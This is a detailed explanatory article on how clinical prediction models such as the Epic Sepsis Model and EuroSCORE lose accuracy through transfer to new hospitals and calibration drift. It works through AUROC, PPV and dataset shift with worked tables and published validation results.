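# How clinical prediction models lose accuracy after deployment, and what this suggests for military classifiers

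## What clinical prediction models do and how their accuracy is measured

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the risk of an outcome, such as death in hospital or kidney injury. Doctors and hospitals use the estimate to decide whom to test, treat or watch more closely. Most of these models are regression equations. According to Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, researchers usually fit such an equation once, to one set of historical records, and it then stays fixed until someone revises it, which happens rarely and on no set schedule. Meanwhile, the patients, treatments and record-keeping keep changing.

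### From the record to the alert

Many hospitals use prediction models to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The models use the patient's electronic record, where nurses enter vital signs, laboratories return blood results and doctors order drugs and scans throughout the day. At fixed intervals, the models compute a new sepsis risk score from the current entries. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the American company Epic builds into its hospital record software, does this every 15 minutes for every patient.

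*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the second version works. The model combines many decision trees and uses 66 features of the record to give a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. When the score passes a threshold, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for first trials, and each health system then picks its own.

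Staff then decide how to respond. A nurse may check the patient at the bedside, a doctor may order cultures and antibiotics, or somebody may dismiss the alert as false. After a dismissal, many hospitals mute further alerts for that patient for some hours. A hospital can also run the model silently, so that the software computes scores in live use but nobody on the ward sees them. The three hospitals in Tuttle and colleagues' study did this in the late summer and autumn of 2024.

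By Epic's own count, 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis prediction model in August 2025, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

### What counts as a case of sepsis

Measuring how often a model is right requires knowing which patients had the outcome. This is easy for death but not for sepsis, because no single test settles the diagnosis and the official definition has changed more than once. *Sepsis in silico* describes these changes. The first consensus definition required infection together with signs of inflammation throughout the body. A 2001 revision graded the condition into sepsis, severe sepsis and septic shock. The current definition, Sepsis-3, dates from 2016 and requires infection together with failing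 organs, which doctors grade on the SOFA scale.

Researchers need a more exact definition than that to identify cases by computer, and three studies used different criteria for what they all call Sepsis-3. Wong and colleagues looked for a body-fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics close together in time, plus a two-point worsening in SOFA score around the same date. Tuttle and colleagues accepted orders for a culture and antibiotics, plus a two-point rise on a shorter bedside scale. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, an evaluation of a different sepsis alert in two emergency departments, required at least four days of intravenous antibiotics.

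*Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* compares three interpretations of sepsis "onset" in one intensive-care database. The number of admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178 depending on the interpretation. Changing the interpretation shifted the models' main accuracy measure by up to 6%, while the best modelling method beat the others by only 1 to 5%.

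A further problem is that a sepsis model's accuracy is always measured against an imperfect label. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their label depends on what clinicians did. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected gets no culture or antibiotics, and is recorded as not having sepsis. *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* compared the consensus criteria with reference labels for the same patients. The criteria caught the onset in only about 55% of cases, and mostly registered the rest late or never.

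### The measures, worked through on one table

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into three bands of predicted risk and raises an alert for everyone in the top band. In the invented numbers below, 100 patients develop sepsis in the first pair of columns and 20 in the second.

| Band | Predicted risk | Sepsis (common) | No sepsis (common) | Sepsis (rare) | No sepsis (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
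| High (alert) | 40% | 60 | 90 | 12 | 98 |
| Middle | 10% | 25 | 225 | 5 | 245 |
| Low | 2.5% | 15 | 585 | 3 | 637 |
| All | | 100 | 900 | 20 | 980 |

In the common case, the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 60% (60 of 100). Its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag, is 90% (810 of 900). Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, is 40% (60 of 150).

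All of these depend on where the hospital sets the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also known as the c-statistic) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. The 100 patients with sepsis and 900 without in the table form 90,000 pairs. The patient with sepsis is in the higher band in 63,225 of them, and the two share a band in 19,800, so the AUROC is (63,225 + 9,900) / 90,000, or 0.81. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

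Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In the common case, this model is perfectly calibrated. Of the 150 patients with a predicted risk of 40%, exactly 40% develop sepsis, and the lower bands match too. If the model had instead predicted 80%, 20% and 5%, it would lead the hospital to expect 200 cases where 100 occur. The AUROC would not reveal this error. It would still be 0.81, because the patients would be ranked in the same order. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the harm such errors can do. If doctors suggest a biopsy whenever the risk of aggressive prostate cancer reaches 10%, a model that overstates the risk will cause many needless biopsies.

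In the rare case, sensitivity is still 60% (12 of 20), specificity is still 90% (882 of 980) and the AUROC is still 0.81. But PPV has dropped from 40% to 11%, since only 12 of 110 alerts are true. Staff who used to see three false alerts for every two true ones now see about eight for each true one. The general rule, where *f* is the frequency of the outcome, is:

PPV = (sensitivity × *f*) / (sensitivity × *f* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *f*))

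As *f* shrinks, false alerts from the large healthy group come to far outnumber the true ones. The model is also no longer well calibrated, because it still predicts a 40% risk for patients in the top band when only 11% of them fall ill. A nurse on this ward would say that the model had got much worse, but a yearly check of its AUROC would show no decline.

In real hospitals, sensitivity and specificity often vary too. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, sepsis occurred in 0.7% of hospital stays among patients under 34 and 7.0% among those over 69. If specificity were the same in both groups, the formula would predict a far lower PPV for the younger patients. Their PPV was higher, 22.9% against 13.7%, because specificity was 99.2% in the younger group and 67.8% in the older group. Attributing a change in PPV to the frequency of the outcome therefore requires checking sensitivity and specificity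 first.

Accuracy figures also depend on whether predictions are counted per stay or per hour, since a model that issues a new score every 15 minutes produces hundreds of scores for a long stay. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated one model on the same 31,951 hospital stays in both ways. Using only the highest score from each stay, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. Using hourly predictions of whether sepsis would follow within eight hours, they found an AUROC of 0.62 and a PPV of about 4%. The first method overstates the model's accuracy, partly because it ignores false alerts that occurred long before onset in patients who developed sepsis. The second depends on an arbitrary time window, and Tuttle and colleagues do not claim that it is definitive. Comparing a per-stay figure with a later hourly one would suggest a large loss of accuracy even if the model's performance had not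 changed.

### Dataset shift

A dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. In *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022) reduce the many types described in the literature to three basic forms. Here, X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome.

The distribution of the inputs, P(X), can change (covariate shift). In *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues cite a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Its performance deteriorated suddenly when the hospital replaced its data software, CareVue, with MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently.

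The frequency of the outcome, P(Y), can change, which is called prior probability shift. In hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the share of patients who developed acute kidney injury during their stay fell from 7.7% to 6.2% between 2003 and 2012. Van Calster and colleagues report that models built on the 2003 patients increasingly overestimated the risk, while their AUROC stayed near 0.75.

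The relation between inputs and outcome can also change, so that the risk for a patient with given data, P(Y|X), is different from before. This is called concept shift. Doctors measure troponin, a protein in the blood, when they suspect a heart attack. Finlayson and colleagues explain that a positive result on older tests almost always meant a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive tests also turn positive in a variety of other conditions, so a positive result in the record now indicates a lower risk of heart attack.

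The forms overlap. The rare case in the table starts as a pure change in frequency, and it alters the risk that goes with each band all the same. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, followed records from one Boston hospital across the change from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes. They found that the inputs had shifted, and so had their relation to death in hospital, although the death rate itself was steady. Models trained on one side of the change generally did worse on the other. (Anonymised dates blur the timing by up to a year.)

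The form of the change matters because some repairs take much more work than others. Wan and colleagues note that the standard remedy for a change in frequency is to adjust one constant in the equation, but the hospital must be able to estimate the new frequency, which is hard in daily practice. A changed relation may require new coefficients or new predictors, and enough recent outcomes to estimate them.

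### Poor at a new site, or worse than before

Developers usually test a model first on patients like those they built it on. An external validation then tests it on patients from a site that was not involved in building it. Some authors also count tests on later patients at the original site. Van Calster and colleagues oppose the common practice of calling a model that has passed such a test "validated". Patients and ways of measuring differ between hospitals and change over time, so one good result shows only how the model performed in one place during one period.

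Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that had an average AUROC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, with an expected range of 0.63 to 0.87 at the next site. They also cite a program that read hip X-rays for fractures and scored 0.78. Its score fell to 0.52, close to guessing, when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture images that matched on patient characteristics and on matters such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order. They think good results from dozens of varied hospitals would be reassuring but would not guarantee good results at the next one. They want more validation than is now usual, including a local test before a hospital starts to use a model and monitoring afterwards.

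Differences between sites and changes over time cause two kinds of failure. A model has poor transportability when it is less accurate at a new site, from the first day, than at the site where it was developed. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a model for the course of rheumatoid arthritis, which had an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital where it was developed and 0.74 at a public hospital. Performance decay is a fall in a model's accuracy over time at the same site.

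One measurement at the new site is enough to show poor transportability, if it is comparable with the developers' figure. Some of the gap between the two figures may come from differences in the patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 on outside data. About a third of that fall occurred because the new patients were more alike, which makes them harder for any model to rank by risk.

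Showing that a model has lost accuracy requires at least two measurements, taken at the same site at different times, with the same definition of the outcome and the same way of counting it. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* makes this kind of comparison for a risk score used by the US Veterans Health Administration, reporting later results as changes from the score's baseline year. The main difficulty is keeping the measurements comparable. Finlayson and colleagues describe new American billing rules for sepsis, after which recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately. The accuracy of a model judged against those records would have seemed to change on that date even if its scores had not. Treatment can also distort the comparison when staff act on an alert and prevent the event it predicted.

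Both failures can occur in one model. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues report its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted a death rate of 5.6%, but 4.1% of patients died. By the end it predicted 7.6%, but 2.8% died. The model fitted these hospitals badly from the start, and it then decayed as the gap between predicted and actual death rates grew from 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend, so the decay was in calibration.

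If someone had measured EuroSCORE only in 2011, anyone who assumed that it had once worked there would have taken the result as a sign of decay. Similarly, a hospital that first tests its sepsis model three years after switching it on and gets a poor result learns only that the model performs worse there than its maker reported. To find out whether the model was ever better there, the hospital needs an early measurement, either from running the model before launch without showing clinicians its scores or from scores and outcomes it has kept since launch.

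## External validations of the Epic Sepsis Model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model (v1) is the best-known clinical prediction model that did worse in hospitals than its developer had reported. Epic built it with data from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and released it in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, which estimates risk from a weighted sum of inputs, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, drug orders and procedures. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Most of the evidence against v1 comes from external validations. Each gives one result per hospital for one period, so it doesn't show whether the model's accuracy fell over time, though people often cite v1 as a model that decayed.

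### The first large test, at Michigan Medicine

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested v1 on 27,697 adults during 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's academic health system between 6 December 2018 and 20 October 2019. They combined two sets of criteria to decide who had sepsis. One was the surveillance definition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The other required a diagnosis code for sepsis, along with two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ failure within six hours of each other.

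By this label, 2,552 stays (6.6%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64.

At a threshold of 6, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). It missed 1,709 sepsis cases. The rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
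| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was therefore 843 / 2,552, or 33%, and PPV was 843 / 6,971, or 12%. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Since 6.6% of all stays involved sepsis, the odds of sepsis after an alert were less than twice the odds for a patient picked at random. Among stays without an alert, 95% were free of sepsis, compared with 93% of all stays.

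Some of the 843 patients needed no alert because their doctors were already treating them. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues counted 183 flagged patients who had not received antibiotics in time, meaning before sepsis or within three hours after it. They made up 7% of the patients with sepsis. A hospital would have had to work through about 38 alerts for each of these patients.

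### Epic's objections

Epic replied that the researchers had tested the model without the local tuning that a hospital should do before launch, had defined sepsis differently, and had chosen a low alert threshold. However, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, their threshold of 6 was within the range that Epic recommended. Epic also disputed the researchers' description of the model as opaque. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes a company representative as saying that customers could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems.

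The objection about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model would also have caught less than the third of cases it caught at 6. The threshold also cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Tuning could raise the AUROC only by changing the model's weights. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes v1 as having static coefficients, which would leave a hospital little to tune except the threshold.

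The objection about the definition is much stronger, and the Michigan team largely accepted it. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It also dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model thus learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

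One later result fits this explanation. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Across its 11,512 stays, v1 had a sensitivity of 86% and a PPV of 34% at a threshold of 5. Michigan used a threshold of 6, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference in results. However, the hospital and the sepsis definition both differed from Michigan's, so the study cannot show how much each contributed.

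Epic's figure and the Michigan figure can therefore both be correct. The model may well have had an AUROC of about 0.8 when the target was a billed case of sepsis, with onset set at the moment of treatment. But such a prediction is of little use to a ward, because its doctors have already decided to treat the patient.

### Scores that rose after the doctors had acted

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the score partly reflects what they already suspect. It can therefore look accurate without alerting them to anything new.

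Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of v1's accuracy came from such information. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine from October 2018 to December 2020, about 5% of them with sepsis, and calculated the model's accuracy using scores up to progressively earlier cut-offs. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole stay. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. HealthITAnalytics reported an AUROC of 0.47, equivalent to 47% on the same measure, when they excluded every score that came after any sign of clinical recognition.

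That is slightly worse than chance, but the figure may overstate the problem. Cutting off the record of a patient with sepsis early leaves fewer scores from which to take the highest, while a patient without sepsis may have days of scores. The results still clearly show that the model ranked patients less accurately when the cut-off was earlier, and clinicians had usually started to act by the time its ranking became useful.

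The 0.63 from 2021 probably overstates how well the model could warn staff of sepsis they had not already recognised. It is almost the same as the 0.62 that Kamran and colleagues found for scores from before patients met the criteria. Their 0.62 still included some patients whose doctors had already recognised the illness, because doctors can give antibiotics hours before the record satisfies a formal definition.

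Raising the threshold, as Epic suggested for some users, delays alerts. EHRIntelligence reported on a study that compared v1 with two simpler scores, one of them a short list of inflammation signs. At thresholds of 8 to 10, v1 was more specific than the simpler scores but missed more cases and flagged them later. Clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before v1's score reached the threshold.

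### Other hospitals

A poor result at one university hospital might be peculiar to that hospital. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested v1 on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), which obtained each hospital's figures from Lyons's team, gives AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. Even the highest was below the lowest value that Epic had reported.

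This spread is more informative than a comparison between separate studies, because one team analysed all nine hospitals over the same period. AUROCs were lowest (0.54 and 0.56) at two hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, and highest (both 0.72) at two hospitals where fewer than 5% did. The pattern is loose, since a hospital with a sepsis rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of only 0.60.

This is probably because hospitals with a lot of sepsis treat sicker patients, who are hard to tell apart. Dutta and colleagues saw this within one health system, using the second version of the model. Its AUROC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where almost every patient has abnormal readings.

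However, v1 still performed poorly in emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black and many were poor, and the researchers thought these patients probably differed from the people whose records Epic had used to build the model. The alert threshold was again 6, and the researchers identified sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria.

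The model raised an alert in 7,183 visits. Over the whole hospital stay, 5,433 patients had sepsis, and the model flagged 2,253 of them. Its sensitivity was therefore 41% and its PPV 31%, both well above the Michigan figures. But for half of those 2,253 patients, the alert came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

Ostermayer and colleagues also calculated accuracy counting only sepsis that occurred within six hours after an alert. The figures they emphasise, a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%, are based on 550 such cases. However, the calculation wrongly places the other 1,703 flagged patients with sepsis in the group without sepsis. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity to 550 / 5,433, or 10%. The 550 also does not match the study's timing analysis, in which 1,126 patients had an alert at most six hours before onset. The exact sensitivity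 for timely alerts is therefore uncertain, although the zero-minute median alone makes the alert look unhelpful.

In a systematic review, Patel and colleagues pooled the published AUROCs for v1 and got 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. The whole interval is below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. Two other Epic models in the review, for hospital readmission and end-of-life care, also performed worse than Epic had reported. Epic's index of general deterioration performed about as well as Epic had reported, with a pooled AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.80 at Epic's own sites.

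The pooled AUROC of 0.65 for sepsis is a poor guide to how the model will perform at the next hospital, because the eleven results behind it vary so much. Patel and colleagues estimate that 99.7% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. The results also come from few places. Nine are from the network that Lyons and colleagues studied, and the other two are from Michigan Medicine, where almost a year of hospital stays falls within both study periods. The pool leaves out Ostermayer and colleagues' study, which does not report the AUROC that the review required, and Cull and colleagues' favourable result.

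### The second version in four health systems

Epic trained its second version (v2), released in 2022, to predict Sepsis-3 instead of billed cases, and hospitals can refit it to their own past patients. In a large prospective study published in February 2026, Wong and colleagues, including the 2021 paper's first and senior authors, evaluated v2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had refitted the model to their own records. Each system had previously used v1 for its alerts, and v1 kept running silently after the switch, so the researchers had both scores for the same patients.

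They set the threshold at each site to the score that caught 60% of the cases, which makes the false alerts comparable.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Period | Nov 2024 – Mar 2025 | Aug 2023 – Feb 2025 | Aug – Sep 2024 | Oct 2023 – Oct 2024 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
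| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Unlike version 1, version 2 performed about as well in external validation as Epic had reported. Epic gave Wong and colleagues a range of 0.83 to 0.86 from its three test sites. Among the external sites, only Michigan was below that range, by 0.01.

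The sites still differed considerably. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it intended or get far too many alerts. Wong and colleagues think v2 is better at detecting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

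The last row of the table deserves more attention than it gets in the abstract. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable without one. This excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour, who made up 30% of all cases at Michigan. Counting them as cases without a warning would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

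The PPVs in the table count each encounter once. The researchers also judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every true one.

On the same patients, v1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14%. V2 did better at every site and every threshold. Part of that advantage came from the design of the comparison. The sites had refitted v2 but not v1, and they judged both by the definition of sepsis on which Epic had trained v2. Clinicians also saw v2's alerts, and an alert could prompt the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate v2's accuracy, but they point out that sepsis rates did not change after the switch and that staff were already used to v1's alerts.

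Tuttle and colleagues tested two of these points at three hospitals that ran v2 silently and without refitting it. Their AUROC of 0.86 per stay falls inside the range of the four health systems, so neither local refitting nor visible alerts seem necessary for a result of that size. When they simulated muting the model for eight hours after each alert, its hourly AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53. They suspect that early false alerts often occur in patients who later develop sepsis, so that muting hides the alert that would have mattered. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts, which it did in their simulation, but they did not report its effect on the AUROC.

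It is less clear whether v2 still depends on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. In the four health systems, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. Dutta and colleagues, at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, found no decline under Sepsis-3 when they used only scores from before an order for cultures or antibiotics. However, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. They nevertheless conclude in their discussion that there was no significant loss before clinical recognition, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

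### The effect of the definition and of who is counted

The Massachusetts study mainly compared definitions of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues trained v2 on some 250,000 local encounters from early 2023 and ran it silently from March to August 2024. They then scored its predictions for 198,494 encounters against each of three common definitions. Sepsis-3, the usual choice in research, was also the training target. SEP-1 comes from the US agency that runs Medicare, which uses it to judge the quality of hospital care. The Adult Sepsis Event, the CDC's surveillance definition, requires both sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

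| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC, all encounters | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |

Changing the definition of sepsis moved the AUROC by up to 0.09, even though the model, the patients and the scores stayed the same. The model's AUROC is highest under SEP-1, but its PPV is highest under Sepsis-3, partly because there are more than twice as many cases under Sepsis-3.

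The choice of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and these patients are mostly easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Wong et al. (2026) included emergency visits, whereas Wong et al. (2021) tested v1 on patients admitted to hospital. Comparing v1's 0.63 with v2's 0.82 to 0.92 therefore exaggerates the improvement, and the fair comparison is the one in which both versions scored the same patients.

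In the original dispute, Epic's lowest reported figure for v1 was 0.13 above the Michigan result. If v1 is as sensitive as v2 to differences in definition, the timing of onset and the mix of patients, those differences alone can produce a gap of about that size. But differences in definition cannot explain the spread from 0.54 to 0.72 across hospitals that Lyons and colleagues analysed together, or the spread of v1's results across four health systems that all used Sepsis-3.

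### Looking for decline in these results

The validations are good evidence that v1 transferred poorly to new hospitals and that its accuracy varied between them, but not that its accuracy declined over time, because the early ones began too soon after its release. Kamran and colleagues' Michigan scores start in October 2018, the year the model was released, and the 2021 study covers December 2018 to October 2019. If v1 had ever worked well at Michigan under that definition, it would have had to lose its accuracy within months. Houston's county hospitals activated the model across their system on 4 December 2022, and Ostermayer and colleagues' study period began four weeks later.

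Time may still have contributed to the gap between Epic's figures and the hospitals'. Epic's development data ended in 2015, three years before the Michigan test, and patients and record-keeping could have changed by then. Separating the effect of time from the effect of place would require testing v1 in 2018 or later, with the original definition, at one of the three health systems where Epic developed it. None of these validations reports such a test.

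Only Michigan has results from widely separated years. In the 2026 study, the lowest AUROC for v1 at any of the four sites was 0.65, so its AUROC at Michigan in the winter of 2024–25 was at least that high, slightly above the 0.63 of 2018–19. The earlier 0.62 and 0.63 do not count as separate results, because their cohorts overlap.

That does not prove that v1 held steady, because the later cohort was defined differently. It included emergency visits, used Sepsis-3 and left out nearly a third of the cases because they lacked an early blood count. In Massachusetts, restricting the analysis to patients admitted from the emergency department lowered v2's AUROC by 0.14. If including emergency visits raised v1's AUROC at Michigan by nearly that much, it could hide a substantial decline. A sound comparison would apply the 2018–19 criteria to the patients admitted in 2024–25 and recalculate v1's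 AUROC.

Dutta and colleagues did track one model at one place, plotting v2's AUROC each week, and detected no drift. Their study lasted less than six months, which is long enough to reveal a sudden failure but not a slow one.

Comparing the separate studies by date is also not a reliable way to measure how the model's accuracy changed. Version 1 scored 0.63 in 2018–19, between 0.54 and 0.72 in 2020–22, and between 0.65 and 0.84 in 2023–25. Read as a trend, these scores would mean that a fixed equation became better at predicting sepsis as it aged.

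## Studies that follow a model over many years

The most direct way to find out whether a model decays is to fit it to early records, apply it unchanged to the patients of each later year, and plot its accuracy. Any change in accuracy must then come from the patients, their treatment or the way staff record it. Most such studies use stored records and models that no ward ever used, so clinicians could not have changed the outcomes by acting on the scores.

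When a model's accuracy falls over the years, the model may be out of date, or the outcome may have become harder for any model to predict. Some researchers separate the two explanations by training a second model on the later patients and testing both models on the same people. If the new model does clearly better, the old one is out of date.

Researchers seldom follow a model over many years. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, checked the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health care and found none whose tests took time into account. One reason is that public hospital databases usually hide true dates to protect patients' privacy. Researchers then pool all the years and split the patients at random, so the test patients come from the same years as the training patients. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the AUROC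 from a random split was usually higher than that of any model a hospital could have had at the time.

### Calibration that drifts while AUROC holds

The kidney-injury models from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which overestimated the risk as the injury became rarer, come from a study of this kind. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models on admissions from 2003 and tested each on the following nine years. Some were regression equations, and others were machine-learning models such as random forests (which combine many decision trees) and neural networks. All seven ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, but they all overestimated the risk. The overestimate grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the machine-learning models.

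Some arithmetic shows how a model can lose calibration without losing AUROC. The injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Suppose that nothing else changed, so that patients with the injury looked the same in the records as before, and so did patients without it. Everyone's odds of injury would then shrink by the same factor:

(0.062 / 0.938) / (0.077 / 0.923) = 0.79

A patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have a true risk of 16.5%, and one with a predicted risk of 5% would have a true risk of 4%. Every prediction would be too high, but the patients would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would not change. Adding the logarithm of the factor, −0.23, to the constant in a logistic regression would correct the error completely.

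In the real data, Davis and colleagues found that the growing overestimates closely followed the falling injury rate, but the relations between the predictors and the injury had changed too, and the models' calibration then drifted in different ways. Davis's 2017 thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, adds models for death within 30 days of admission to the same hospitals. Their accuracy in ranking patients by risk also held steady while their calibration worsened. Random forests and neural networks again drifted less than most regressions, though one regression that shrinks its coefficients to avoid overfitting did about as well as the random forest.

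The EuroSCORE model for heart surgery drifted much further. *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2012) compared its predictions with the deaths in British and Irish records from 2001 to 2011. For every 100 deaths the model predicted, 76 patients died at the start of that period and 37 at the end.

Two opposite trends caused this. The patients' mean age rose from 64.6 to 67.2 years, and the share of operations that were simple coronary bypasses fell from 67.5% to 51.2%, so the model predicted more deaths. But fewer patients died, because surgery and aftercare had improved since the 1990s, when EuroSCORE's developers collected their data. Van Calster and colleagues report a suggestion that the two trends are linked, because better care may have made surgeons more willing to operate on riskier patients.

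The drift seems to have continued after 2011. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers a complete national series from 2002 to 2016, reports that mean predicted risk for patients in their seventies rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while their death rate fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

This error matters because people also use EuroSCORE to judge surgeons and hospitals. By 2011, a hospital with typical patients could have had twice the average death rate and still had fewer deaths than the model predicted. The AUROC showed no downward trend, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem.

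A new version, EuroSCORE II, followed in 2012. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, its developers used data on 22,381 patients from 43 countries. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* covered 1,486 operations at a Latin American centre from January 2019 to February 2026. The model predicted that 3.1% of the patients would die, and 7.9% did. It predicted too few deaths in every full year, with no significant trend, so the problem is poor transportability rather than decay. However, the centre had only 9 to 24 deaths in each full year, so the study could have missed a modest trend.

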